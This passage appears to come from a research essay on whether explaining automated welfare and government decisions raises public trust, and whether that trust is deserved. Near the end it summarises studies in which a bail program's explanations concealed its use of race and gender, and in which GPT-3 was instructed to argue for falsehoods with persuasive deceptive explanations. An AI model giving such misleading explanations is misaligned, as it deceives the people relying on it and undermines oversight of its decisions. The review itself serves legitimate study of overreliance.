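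The number of people wrongly refused is uncertain. In the High Court, the organisations cited a 2021 report that suggested a false rejection rate of 35 per cent. On appeal, they put the error rate of the databases at 33 per cent and said that 99 per cent of applicants' appeals failed, according to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026). Both sets of figures come from one side of the dispute. Nearly all the applicants' appeals could have been unfounded, but the tribunal has little chance of finding out because it is not allowed to look at new evidence.

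The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the Treasury warned of costs of up to R139 billion a year if the High Court's ruling stands, and that the judges asked whether the online system unfairly excludes people without phones or internet access. The court reserved judgment and had still not ruled three months later. Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reports that the government was delaying a planned replacement for the grant until the court ruled. The part of the High Court's ruling about new evidence may be the most likely to survive, because the government conceded in that court that its appeal procedure was too narrow.

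## Whether explanations raise or lower public trust

South Africa's grant applicants had reason to distrust the system regardless of what their refusals contained. Ms A's office hopes, by contrast, that a good letter will make her trust the office more. This is premise 4, that giving people reasons raises their trust. Researchers can test it fairly directly by giving reasons to some people and not to others. Most such experiments have found that trust rises, but some have found no increase, and under certain conditions trust falls.

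### Fairness, trust and behaviour

The office could ask Ms A whether it treated her fairly, ask how much she trusts it, or watch what she does next. These measures may disagree. She might consider the check unfair but send the payslip anyway because she needs the money. She might also trust the office and appeal because she expects it to listen, so an office that took appeals as a sign of distrust would misread her. Perceived fairness is therefore only indirect evidence of trust, and neither fairness nor trust shows how people will behave.

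Results also depend on what researchers compare. An experiment that compares letters with and without reasons tests premise 4. An experiment that compares two styles of explanation may find no difference even if both styles raise trust a great deal.

### Fairness ratings in Germany

Henning and Langenbach tested five kinds of letter on 4,250 people aged 18 to 69, who matched the German population in age, gender and education. Each participant read about three people awaiting a decision. An Afghan asylum seeker in Cologne wanted to move to a reception centre in Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother wanted a bilingual daycare place within walking distance, and a graduate in business psychology wanted to join a master's programme in psychology. Participants then read the authority's letter to each applicant. About half saw letters signed by an official, and the rest saw unsigned letters stating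 that the decision was entirely automated.

Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how fair the decision was and how fairly the authority had treated the applicant. Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings. Each participant saw only one kind of reason. The table shows how the daycare letter worded each kind, and how much each kind raised the average rating across all three cases compared with a letter that gave no reason.

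| Kind of reason | What the daycare letter added to the refusal | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty formula | The authority allocates places under the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| Abstract rule | Allocation depends on the capacity of the chosen centres | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Counterfactual | The rule, and that the mother could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away | +0.74 | +1.10 |
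| Causal | The rule, and that the centres she chose had no free place | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Reasons about the individual case had by far the largest effect, and they helped automated decisions more than human ones. People rated human decisions as fairer with every type of letter, by more than 0.47 points when it contained no reason, an empty formula or an abstract rule, and by about 0.2 when it contained a causal or counterfactual reason. In the asylum and university cases, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

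The empty formula is a placebo explanation, since every public authority is supposed to follow the applicable regulations. It still produced about a quarter of the gain that a causal reason did for automated decisions, and almost half for human ones. People evidently respond in part to being given any reason at all. Henning and Langenbach write that public agencies "can already profit in terms of perceived fairness" from such minimal reasons. This is correct as a prediction about ratings, but fairness ratings, like the satisfaction ratings in the pension experiment, can be high even when a letter contains no information.

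Participants also could not tell whether a reason was true. They had no way to check whether the centres were full, so they would have given the same ratings to a rationalisation with the same wording. The experiment therefore supports premise 4 but is not evidence for or against premise 2.

The results for individual cases did not always match the averages. In the daycare case, the causal reason did clearly better than the counterfactual one, perhaps because "if you had considered centres further away" sounds as if the mother were to blame. In the university case, the abstract rule raised ratings by only 0.17, compared with 0.51 for the empty formula. The university's rule was much longer than the others, and Henning and Langenbach suspect information overload, though the cases differed in too many ways to be sure. Together, all the factors in their analysis, including age, education and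 experience with the procedure, accounted for only 7 to 12 per cent of the variation in ratings within a case.

The paper has since been revised and retitled *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, and its May 2025 abstract reports the same main results. The Max Planck group humanet3 announced the paper's publication in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in November 2025.

### Following the advice of the Dutch police

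Fairness ratings don't measure whether people act differently. The Dutch police have an online tool for people who believe a seller or web shop has cheated them. It advises them whether to file a report. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments with a mock version of the tool. Every participant received the same recommendation, followed by one of several explanations or none, and then decided whether to file a report.

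In the first experiment, with 717 people, the explanation covered the procedure, the rationale for the recommendation, or both. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), the published version, reports that any explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second experiment, with 1,005 people, added instructions on how to get the result they wanted, which Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues describe as having a limited but real effect. They found little variation between the types of explanation, and the paper suggests that people may be responding to the government's visible effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. This would also explain the German result with the empty formula.

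Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police* describes the same research somewhat differently, reporting that a specific reason had a substantial effect and a procedural explanation a small one. If that is correct, the type of explanation mattered more than the published summary implies, and the police results are closer to the German ones.

The police then asked Nieuwenhuizen to rewrite the real tool's messages advising people not to file a report. The new messages gave specific reasons, for example that the police system listed the web shop as trustworthy, or that the person had not waited long enough. Before the change, 72 per cent of people who received this advice filed a report anyway. In the experiment, 9.4 per cent of those who received a specific reason did.

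The contrast between those figures is weak evidence about the effect of the reasons, because the 72 per cent figure comes from people who believed they had lost money and the 9.4 per cent figure from survey participants who had lost nothing. A fair test would compare real users before and after Nieuwenhuizen rewrote the messages, which she hoped to do. Following the advice also isn't always good. If the police wrongly list a web shop as trustworthy, a persuasive reason can keep a victim from reporting the fraud.

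### Visa refusals and suspected welfare fraud

*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports the experiment closest to Ms A's situation. Grimmelikhuijsen tested a refused visa application, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have a lot. He also separated two things that people often call transparency. An algorithm is accessible if outsiders can inspect it, and explainable if the authority can say how the algorithm reached its result.

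Explaining the decision raised trust more than making the algorithm accessible did. The benefit partly extended to the human decision-maker, so an explanation of Ms A's score might also make her trust Ms B somewhat more. But the effects were not robust across the two cases. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the experiment in China in *A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”*. Explanations again raised trust, and unlike in the original, accessibility mattered too. The effects of transparency were greater where officials had more discretion, which is encouraging for a benefit office because deciding whether to suspect someone of fraud involves plenty of it.

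*Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports survey experiments in Finland in which 3,245 citizens and 842 top-level public administrators judged automated decisions in child protection. Transparency about the algorithm and leaving officials some discretion each raised perceived legitimacy in both groups, but the effects were larger among the administrators. Senior officials who judge a new explanatory letter by their own reaction may therefore overestimate its effect on the public.

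### How strong the relationship is overall

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies selected from 1,305 published between 2017 and 2024. They found an average correlation of 0.20 between the explainability of AI systems and people's trust in them, with a margin of about 0.02 in either direction when they allowed for real differences between the studies. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

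A correlation of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Its square is 0.04, so differences in explainability are associated with about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. It isn't an estimate of what would happen if a benefit office started giving reasons, because Atf and Lewis searched the computing literature, not research on public bodies, and their 90 studies range from interactive dashboards to decision trees. A correlation can also arise because people who already trust a system find it easier to believe they understand it.

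Results vary widely among the studies behind such averages. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people made loan decisions with the help of AI systems and rated their trust from 1 to 5. Average trust was 2.98 with no explanation, 3.51 with a basic one, 3.87 with one that gave context and 4.22 with an interactive one. Yet in the university admissions experiment by Cheng and colleagues, interactive explanations improved understanding but did not change trust.

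### Experiments that found no effect, or a fall

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’*, can look like evidence against premise 4. They showed people invented cases in which a computer had turned someone down for a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, or had frozen their bank account on suspicion of money laundering. The cases came with one of four styles of explanation:

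- a feature attribution
- a counterfactual explanation
- a similar earlier customer and what happened to them
- statistics on how often people of the same age, gender or experience got a good result

In an online experiment, 325 people each saw either one of four styles of explanation or no explanation. The style made hardly any difference to how fair or deserved they found the decisions. But the reported tests compare the four styles with each other, so they do not show whether an explanation was better than none.

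The styles did matter to another 65 people, who saw all four applied to the same person. They tended to rate decisions as less fair when the explanation cited a similar earlier customer. A participant in the accompanying interviews had objected to this style because one man's poor performance did not mean another would do badly. Someone else said the statistics were "simply reducing a human being to a percentage". The two experiments' results probably differ because people in the second could compare the styles. Ms A will normally see one letter from one office, so she may not notice that a better kind of explanation was available.

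René Kizilcec's *How much information?* (2016) has clearer evidence that more explanation can lower trust. In an online course, students marked each other's essays, and an algorithm adjusted the marks to correct for harsh or careless markers. Students received one of three levels of explanation. Those whose grade was lower than they had expected trusted the process less, unless they were told how the adjustment worked. Their trust was again lower if they got the most detailed explanation, which also showed the original marks and how the algorithm had changed them. Among students who got the grade they expected, the amount of explanation made no difference to trust.

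The most detailed version was longer, but it also showed disappointed students the raw marks, and some of them could then see that their classmates had given them higher marks than the final grade. This information can lower trust because it is long and tiring to read or because it gives people something to object to. An office should respond quite differently in the two cases, so the result does not establish that authorities should keep explanations short.

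Bjorn Kleizen and colleagues (2023) tested a different kind of reassurance in *Do citizens trust trustworthy artificial intelligence?* In two survey experiments, they told members of the public about measures to make government AI projects ethical, such as legal compliance, limits on data collection, human control and checks for discrimination. These assurances had little or no effect on trust or on support for the projects. People's existing trust in government, trust in AI and privacy concerns were much better predictors. The assurances resemble the empty formula in the German experiment, which did have an effect. A likely reason is that the formula came with a decision about a particular person, whereas the assurances were about a project that participants had no dealings with.

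### The cost of saying that a computer was involved

An honest letter to Ms A has to disclose that a program flagged her claim, and this disclosure alone can reduce trust. *'To whom am I speaking?'* describes an experiment in which people read identical online chats between a crime victim and the police, but some learned that the police operator was a person and others that it was a chatbot. Readers consistently preferred the human operator and even thought the human had given clearer explanations.

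Disclosure seems to reduce trust outside government too. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that person had used AI in their work. Trust fell further when a third party revealed it.

Henning and Langenbach's figures allow a rough estimate of whether good reasons can make up for this loss. The estimate starts from a letter that gives no reasons and is signed by an official.

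| Letter | Fairness rating compared with a signed letter without reasons |
|---|---|
| Automated, no reason | −0.58 |
| Automated, empty formula | −0.28 |
| Automated, abstract rule | −0.10 |
| Automated, counterfactual reason | +0.53 |
| Automated, causal reason | +0.64 |
| Signed by an official, causal reason | +0.82 |

An authority that discloses automation and adds only a formula or a general rule ends up with less trust than it started with. Giving reasons about the individual case raises trust by more than the disclosure lowers it. The best-rated letter, in the last row, gives a specific reason and attributes the decision to a person, so an office that cared only about ratings would let Ms B sign and never mention the program. Schilke and Reimann's result about third parties suggests that this could backfire if a journalist or a court later revealed the program's role.

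Offices can also make decisions seem fairer by adding a person to the process. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair governance with humans and machines*, found that people rated fully automated decisions as least fair and machine predictions with a high degree of human involvement as fairest. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people also saw human judges as fairer than robot judges, but that a hearing could reduce the gap.

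Human involvement may reassure people even when it is nominal. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 people judged decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The gap disappeared when a person reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the review was minimal. The researchers call the resulting risk "human-washing", in which nominal oversight lends legitimacy to a flawed process. In Ms A's case, the sentence "Ms B then decided to ask you about your earnings" would probably reassure people equally whether Ms B had spent ten seconds or an hour on the file.

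### Bad news and earlier experience

Much of the disagreement between these experiments has to do with who received the explanation and what had happened to them. In Kizilcec's course, explanations affected only the students who were disappointed. In the police chats, people responded better when the police promised to come than when they only recorded the crime. Binns and colleagues asked participants separately whether they understood a decision, whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome. Ratings of the process's fairness correlated more strongly with ratings of the outcome (0.69) than with ratings of understanding (0.40).

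They also dropped a case in which a computer chose passengers to remove from an overbooked flight, because almost everyone interviewed found it very unfair. An explanation can't do much about a decision that people reject outright. It can have the most effect when people have had bad news and are still unsure whether it was fair. Ms A is probably in that position on the day the letter arrives, so an explanation could affect her more than an average over the whole public suggests.

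A benefit recipient's earlier experience may lower her trust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports on surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain about the use of AI in welfare decisions. Benefit recipients were more sceptical than people not on benefits, who systematically overestimated recipients' trust in AI even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. This finding is another reason for people who design fraud checks, few of whom live on benefits, not to rely on their own reactions.

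Explanations may still work on people who start out sceptical, because a sceptical claimant has more trust to gain than a contented one. But people who distrust an institution may treat its explanations as part of the problem. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), an experiment on predictive policing with lay people and retired officers, states this view in its title. In the experiments by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, human review removed the fairness gap among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. In *‘Just like I thought’*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), explanations had no effect on the trust of Dutch police officers, who trusted recommendations that matched their own judgement.

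Atf and Lewis describe an example from Vienna, where residents helped to develop a website that showed them their carbon footprint. The residents appreciated the detailed explanation of how the site calculated the figures, but the explanation did little to change their experience or their plans to use the site. They trusted the site mostly because researchers had built it rather than a for-profit company.

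### What the explanation reveals

In the German daycare letter, the causal reason was that the centres had no free places, which hardly anyone could object to. Ms A's letter says that the office counted her house moves, which she may well find insulting or absurd. Henning and Langenbach point out that the decisions in their study had clear criteria that led directly to the outcome. They leave open how well reasons would work in more contested cases, or where the criteria are only correlated with what the authority wants to know. A fraud score relies on such correlations, so their figure of 1.22 points may be close to the best an office can hope for.

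In interviews by Binns and colleagues, two participants understood the explanations but reacted in opposite ways, depending on whether they found the reasons acceptable. One objected to decisions based on a person's birthplace or gender because nobody chooses them. The other endorsed the refusal of a loan because the applicant could have asked for less money.

Differences in how often offices give objectionable reasons could alone produce conflicting results. Suppose an acceptable reason raises a claimant's trust rating by 1.2 points and an objectionable one lowers it by 1.5. If an office gives objectionable reasons in 20 per cent of its letters, ratings rise by an average of 0.66 points. At 44 per cent the average hardly changes, and at 60 per cent it falls by 0.42. Three researchers, each studying one of these offices, would report a gain, no effect and a loss, even though claimants at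 all three reacted to each kind of reason in the same way.

Most experiments avoid this problem because the researchers write the reasons themselves and tend to write sensible ones, whereas a real office has to report whatever its program did. Premise 4 is therefore best supported for reasons that are specific to the case and acceptable to the reader. There is much less evidence on specific but objectionable reasons, and it suggests that they lower trust. An office that gets this result should revise its decision criteria before rewording its letters.

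The amount of detail seems to matter less than this. Long rules may have lost the German university some goodwill, but trust ratings in the loan experiment were highest when explanations were interactive and people could ask for more. A short letter with a link to the full rule, like the one proposed for Ms A, would fit both findings.

### From a single letter to an institution

Nearly all this evidence comes from people who read about strangers, once, on a screen. Someone who receives a fraud letter reads it more anxiously, remembers it longer and tells other people about it. It is also uncertain whether the results for a letter carry over to trust in the institution. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Only about 8 per cent dealt with public administration. Nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys, which are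 poorly suited to showing what causes trust, and about 12 per cent used survey experiments. Biały and colleagues note that trust in institutions can act as a proxy for confidence in their AI systems. If so, trust in the institution may affect how people judge the letter more than the letter affects that trust. People who trust the benefit office would believe its reasons, while those who don't would look for omissions.

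In *Trust and transparency in algorithmic governance*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) criticises the focus on explainable algorithms and accessible code for ignoring the organisation around them. Her doctoral research, summarised in Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*, distinguishes two ways transparency can lead to trust. People can learn why an algorithm produced a certain result, which is the effect the experiments test. Transparency can also push the agency to improve its algorithms, because it has to account for them, and people may then come to trust it more. An experiment with a single letter could not detect this second effect, because it takes years and depends on the agency's conduct.

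Amsterdam's Smart Check program scored applications for welfare benefits to help officials decide which ones to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* described the project in June 2025. Before a live pilot in 2023, the city chose a model that people can inspect, limited it to 15 inputs, left out nationality and gender, tested it for bias and consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council still opposed the program. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others and did no better than the caseworkers, so the city abandoned it.

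Nobody measured public trust before and after the pilot, so it cannot show whether explanations raise or lower trust. But it fits the finding by Kleizen and colleagues that ethical safeguards do little to win over people with other reasons for concern. The recipients on the council were asked to accept a system for suspecting people like them, and a readable model did not change that. Their doubts also proved justified, so it is hard to blame their lack of trust on poor communication.

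Public registers are a more common attempt to build trust in whole institutions. In November 2025, the Canadian government published its first register of the AI systems it uses or is developing. An entry includes the system's purpose, users, developer, data sources, capabilities and results. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. They report that 86 per cent of the systems serve internal efficiency, and argue that the register systematically obscures the human discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that the systems require. They conclude that it offers "visibility without contestability".

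If Ms A's office appeared in such a register, she could learn that it had a fraud-scoring program and who had built it. She would probably not learn what caseworkers do with a score of 75 or how many flags lead to nothing. Das and colleagues studied the entries, not the public's reaction to them, so their work cannot show whether the register raised or lowered trust. It probably has no effect on most people's trust, because they will never open it.

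For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands, at the public bodies that compile registers and at the oversight authorities and campaign groups that might use them. The public bodies disclosed information selectively, and neither the authorities nor the campaigners had so far found the registers useful. But she also found signs that registers could discipline the public bodies, and she calls them a meaningful box-ticking exercise. For example, Ms A's office would have to find out why its program counts house moves before it could fill in an entry.

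## Whether the trust that explanations create is deserved

A letter that makes Ms A trust the office more may only have led her to trust a mistaken decision. According to Premise 5, people's trust rises more for sound decisions than for unsound ones. Researchers can test this if they know which of a system's outputs are right. They count how often people accept right and wrong outputs, with and without an explanation. An explanation creates deserved trust if it leads people to accept right outputs more often and wrong ones less often.

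Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, define overreliance as accepting a wrong output and underreliance as rejecting a right one. They report that overreliance is more common in experiments. Overreliance is also the mistake that harms Ms A, because the office investigates innocent claimants when Ms B, the caseworker, accepts unsound flags.

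### More acceptance without better judgement

Suppose Ms B accepts 70 per cent of sound flags and 70 per cent of unsound ones, and an explanation persuades her to accept 90 per cent of each. She now trusts the program more but is no better at telling sound flags from unsound ones. The effect on her decisions depends entirely on how good the program is. The table shows the results for 200 flags, counting a decision as correct if she accepts a sound flag or rejects an unsound one.

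| Program | Sound flags | Correct decisions, before → after | Unsound flags accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 160 | 124 → 148 | 28 → 36 |
| Usually wrong | 50 | 80 → 60 | 105 → 135 |

With the better program, Ms B makes 24 more correct decisions, but only because she overrules it less often. She could have made 160 correct decisions by accepting every flag without reading it. The second row matches the record in her notice, where 150 of 200 similar flags led to nothing. In that case, the same explanation leads her to make 20 fewer correct decisions.

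When a system is more accurate than the people using it, explanations can improve their accuracy just by making them defer to it more. Vasconcelos and colleagues raise this doubt about several earlier studies with such systems. When researchers made the system and participants about equally accurate, participants decided no better with explanations than with the system's output alone.

### Job counsellors who saw SHAP

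Some of the best evidence about real officials comes from a public employment service in the European Union, where counsellors must judge how likely each newly registered jobseeker is to be out of work for a year or more. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, gave them a program that rated this risk as low, medium or high, using 95 inputs. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 79 counsellors at three job centres also saw a SHAP explanation listing the six inputs that most affected the rating. Another 77 counsellors, at three other centres, saw only the rating. All of them could keep or replace the rating, and then stated their confidence in the final assessment on a scale from 1 to 5.

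To infer what counsellors believed, the researchers looked at which facts best predicted the counsellors' final assessments, such as a jobseeker's age or receipt of a particular subsidy. They compared cases in which SHAP listed at least four of these facts with cases in which it listed none. For counsellors who did not see SHAP's list, the researchers used the list SHAP would have shown.

| Counsellors' own causes on the SHAP list | Confidence without SHAP | Confidence with SHAP |
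|---|---|---|
| None | 3.88 | 3.63 |
| At least four | 3.73 | 3.77 |

Counsellors who saw SHAP explanations were relatively more confident, by 0.28 points, when the explanations matched what they already believed. This was mostly because unfamiliar reasons lowered their confidence, while familiar ones hardly raised it. Wan and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. A counsellor would still be more confident when the program agreed with their belief about age, even if that belief was wrong or the program was wrong about the jobseeker.

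*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the same experiment, compares the assessments with what happened to the jobseekers in 5,728 cases that the program had rated as high risk. The program tended to treat a university degree as a sign of higher risk, while counsellors tended to lower the rating for graduates. When the SHAP explanation did not list education, counsellors who saw the explanation were correct about 3.5 percentage points less often than those who did not see it. When it did list education, their accuracy fell by a further 10.4 points.

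Most of that further loss came from cases in which counsellors changed the rating. The explanation also made them less confident about those changes, but they still made them. Wan and colleagues suggest that the explanation drew attention to the surprising fact and away from others that mattered. Nobody measured what counsellors were looking at, so this is an interpretation.

The conflict is not necessarily harmful. If the counsellors had known something about graduates that the program did not, seeing the degree on the list might have helped them correct it. Wan and colleagues point out that an organisation cannot know in advance whether the counsellors or the program will be right. The experiment randomly assigned only six job centres to its two groups, so differences between centres could account for part of the results. Such differences would not easily explain, however, why the effect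 on confidence grew with the amount of overlap. Many of the jobseekers were also looking for work during the pandemic, when older patterns of unemployment may not have held.

Ms B could react either way to the house moves on her notice. If she already thinks that people who move often have something to hide, she will be more confident in the flag. If she finds the idea absurd, she may drop the case without comparing the wage figures.

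### Risk scores and residence permits

In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) asked 559 online workers to estimate how likely each of 30 real defendants was to commit another crime before trial. Some participants saw only the defendant's profile, and some also saw a program's risk score. The rest saw the score with a fuller or more selective version of either a SHAP explanation or three counterfactuals.

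The researchers graded every estimate by subtracting the squared error from 1, so an estimate of 70 per cent for someone who did reoffend received 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The program alone averaged 0.80. People who saw its score without an explanation averaged 0.76, and the four groups with explanations averaged between 0.74 and 0.76. Seeing the score improved people's estimates, but explaining it did not improve them further. Participants in most groups rated the explanations moderately to very useful, yet those who found them more useful did not make better estimates.

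People who saw the fuller counterfactuals, which could change any of the six facts about a defendant, made better estimates for defendants whom the score had misjudged. They were also the only group whose opinion of the program's accuracy matched the accuracy they had experienced. These results are encouraging for the proposal to give Ms A several counterfactuals, but Ibrahim and colleagues compared many groups on many measures, so a few favourable results could be due to chance. Some participants also complained that the counterfactuals showed how the program could have decided differently, but not why it decided as it did.

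In *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (2020), Janssen, Hartog and colleagues at Delft University of Technology compared a system that people can read with one that they cannot. Participants decided 30 applications for asylum or a residence permit, modelled on those that the Dutch immigration service handles. They worked either unaided or with suggestions from written business rules or a machine-learning program. Participants could inspect the rules and their input data, but the machine-learning program showed only a suggestion and its degree of certainty. Half of each system's suggestions were wrong.

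| Participants | Correct without help (of 30) | Correct with machine learning | Correct with business rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 21.2 | 23.1 | 24.3 |
| Experienced | 25.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |

Both systems helped, and the readable one helped more. Someone who followed every suggestion would have got only 15 cases right, so participants were rejecting many of the wrong ones. But even experienced participants with readable rules made almost three mistakes on average. Janssen and colleagues conclude that being able to trace a decision is not enough for people to catch every error.

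The cause of the improvement is unclear. A suggestion that is right half the time on a question with two possible answers is no more informative than a coin toss, so the benefit must have come from something else, perhaps the displayed rules, the certainty figure or a second look at the case. The two systems also differed in more than readability. Most participants were master's students, and Janssen and colleagues counted the international students as experienced because they had applied for a Dutch visa themselves. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about experienced officials, though it suggests that knowing the procedure from the applicant's side is useful.

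### Empty and misleading reasons

In the classic experiment on placebo explanations, reported in 1978 by the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues, someone asked to go ahead of people waiting to use a photocopier. For five pages, 60 per cent agreed to a bare request, 94 per cent agreed when the person gave a real reason (being in a rush), and 93 per cent agreed when the reason was only "because I have to make copies". For 20 pages, however, the empty reason worked no better than no reason, at 24 per cent each, while the real one raised agreement to 42 per cent. People apparently paid more attention to the reason's content when agreeing meant a longer wait.

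In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the idea on an automated system. They gave 30 people a prototype app that recommended food, with real explanations, placebo explanations or none. People trusted the app about as much with placebo explanations as with real ones. With about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, but its result fits the larger German experiment, in which an empty formula raised fairness ratings.

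A placebo explanation doesn't help people tell a sound flag from an unsound one, so it can only shift acceptance of both. A misleading explanation can do worse, because it hides the fact that would have led people to reject the system. In 2020, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani built a program for bail decisions that relied on race and gender, and showed explanations of it to people who knew the field. The explanations matched the program's outputs closely but named correlated factors instead of race and gender. They made people more willing to trust a program they would have rejected had they known what it used.

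### Persuasive explanations from language models

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how people respond when a language model explains right and wrong answers. They gave 308 American adults difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw the model's answer, which was right half the time, and then gave their own. The model's answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

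| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The explanations failed the test because people accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones. The difference between the two became less unfavourable, but Kim and colleagues do not report that it changed significantly. Sources passed because they raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.

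The first row looks odd because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible from the start. This may limit how far the exact figures apply elsewhere. Explanations also made people feel they had less left to find out. When answers came without sources, adding an explanation cut the share of people who said they would probably ask a follow-up question from 71 to 28 per cent for right answers and from 65 to 28 per cent for wrong ones.

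Sources helped, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Some who clicked found that the source contradicted the model, and then followed the source. The links in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, but an office could not assume the same of every reference a language model produces.

People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself: they accepted 70 per cent of these answers, compared with 83 per cent of wrong answers with consistent explanations. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil said "yes" and then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. A language model can make a false story consistent too, so a letter deserves no extra trust for being fluent and free of contradictions.

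Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested deliberate deception, which Kim and colleagues' experiment did not involve. They instructed GPT-3, now a very old model, to argue for falsehoods as well as truths. The 1,192 participants rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw the system's verdict and could revise their rating. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation.

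False verdicts without explanations raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by about 1.7. Deceptive explanations increased these effects by another 0.3 and 0.7 points, respectively. They also changed people's minds more than honest explanations did, though this may be partly because honest explanations often confirm what readers already think.

People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely to believe a false one when it came with a deceptive explanation. An office should therefore not assume that experienced caseworkers will recognize a bad reason. Readers were somewhat better at resisting a false headline when its explanation did not logically support its conclusion.

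Similar problems appear when people read step-by-step reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in chains of thought and found that people detected fewer of them when they agreed with the model and trusted it more. They were particularly poor at noticing missing steps. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that mistakes are harder to spot the more a model's language resembles understanding. Ms A would probably not notice if a fluent letter left out the house moves.

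### When checking costs less than redoing the work

The case for explanations is strongest where readers can use them to check an answer quickly. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people who overrely on a system are often making a choice, though not always a conscious one. They weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it. In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

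p × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, L is the loss from accepting a wrong output, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose three in four of Ms B's flags are unsound, and accepting an unsound one leads to 20 minutes of correspondence later. Checking a flag then saves her 0.75 × 20 = 15 minutes on average. If checking means working through the whole file for 40 minutes, she will accept the flag unchecked. If the notice puts the two wage figures side by side, she can compare them in two minutes and probably will. If it lists 17 weighted inputs that take 40 minutes to verify, she will still accept the flag unchecked.

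Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with the help of a simulated AI system that was right 80 per cent of the time. In the first study, half the participants saw only the suggested exit, while the others also saw the system's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall. The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, but made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, which people could solve themselves without much trouble.

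The form of the explanation mattered as much as the difficulty of the task. When the system described the same path in words, such as "left, up, right", people accepted more wrong suggestions than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. In an exploratory study, the system turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw that version, so the rate is unlikely to stay at exactly zero in a larger group. Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid 50 cents for a correct answer instead of one cent.

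This account can explain many of the disappointing results elsewhere. When a reader judges an answer about a text, checking the explanation takes about as long as reading the text. People may then use the explanation to finish sooner. Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) found in *The effects of explanations on automation bias* that explanations made people faster but did not reduce errors from relying too much on the system, and sometimes increased them.

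But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because anyone who can follow a path to the exit without crossing a wall knows that the answer is right, however the system found it. The highlighted path is therefore a complete justification. In a benefit file, the wage figures come closest, because a payslip can settle which one is correct. Ms B has no similar way to check that two house moves indicate fraud. The system also revealed its mistakes in every maze it got wrong, which a rationalisation would not do.

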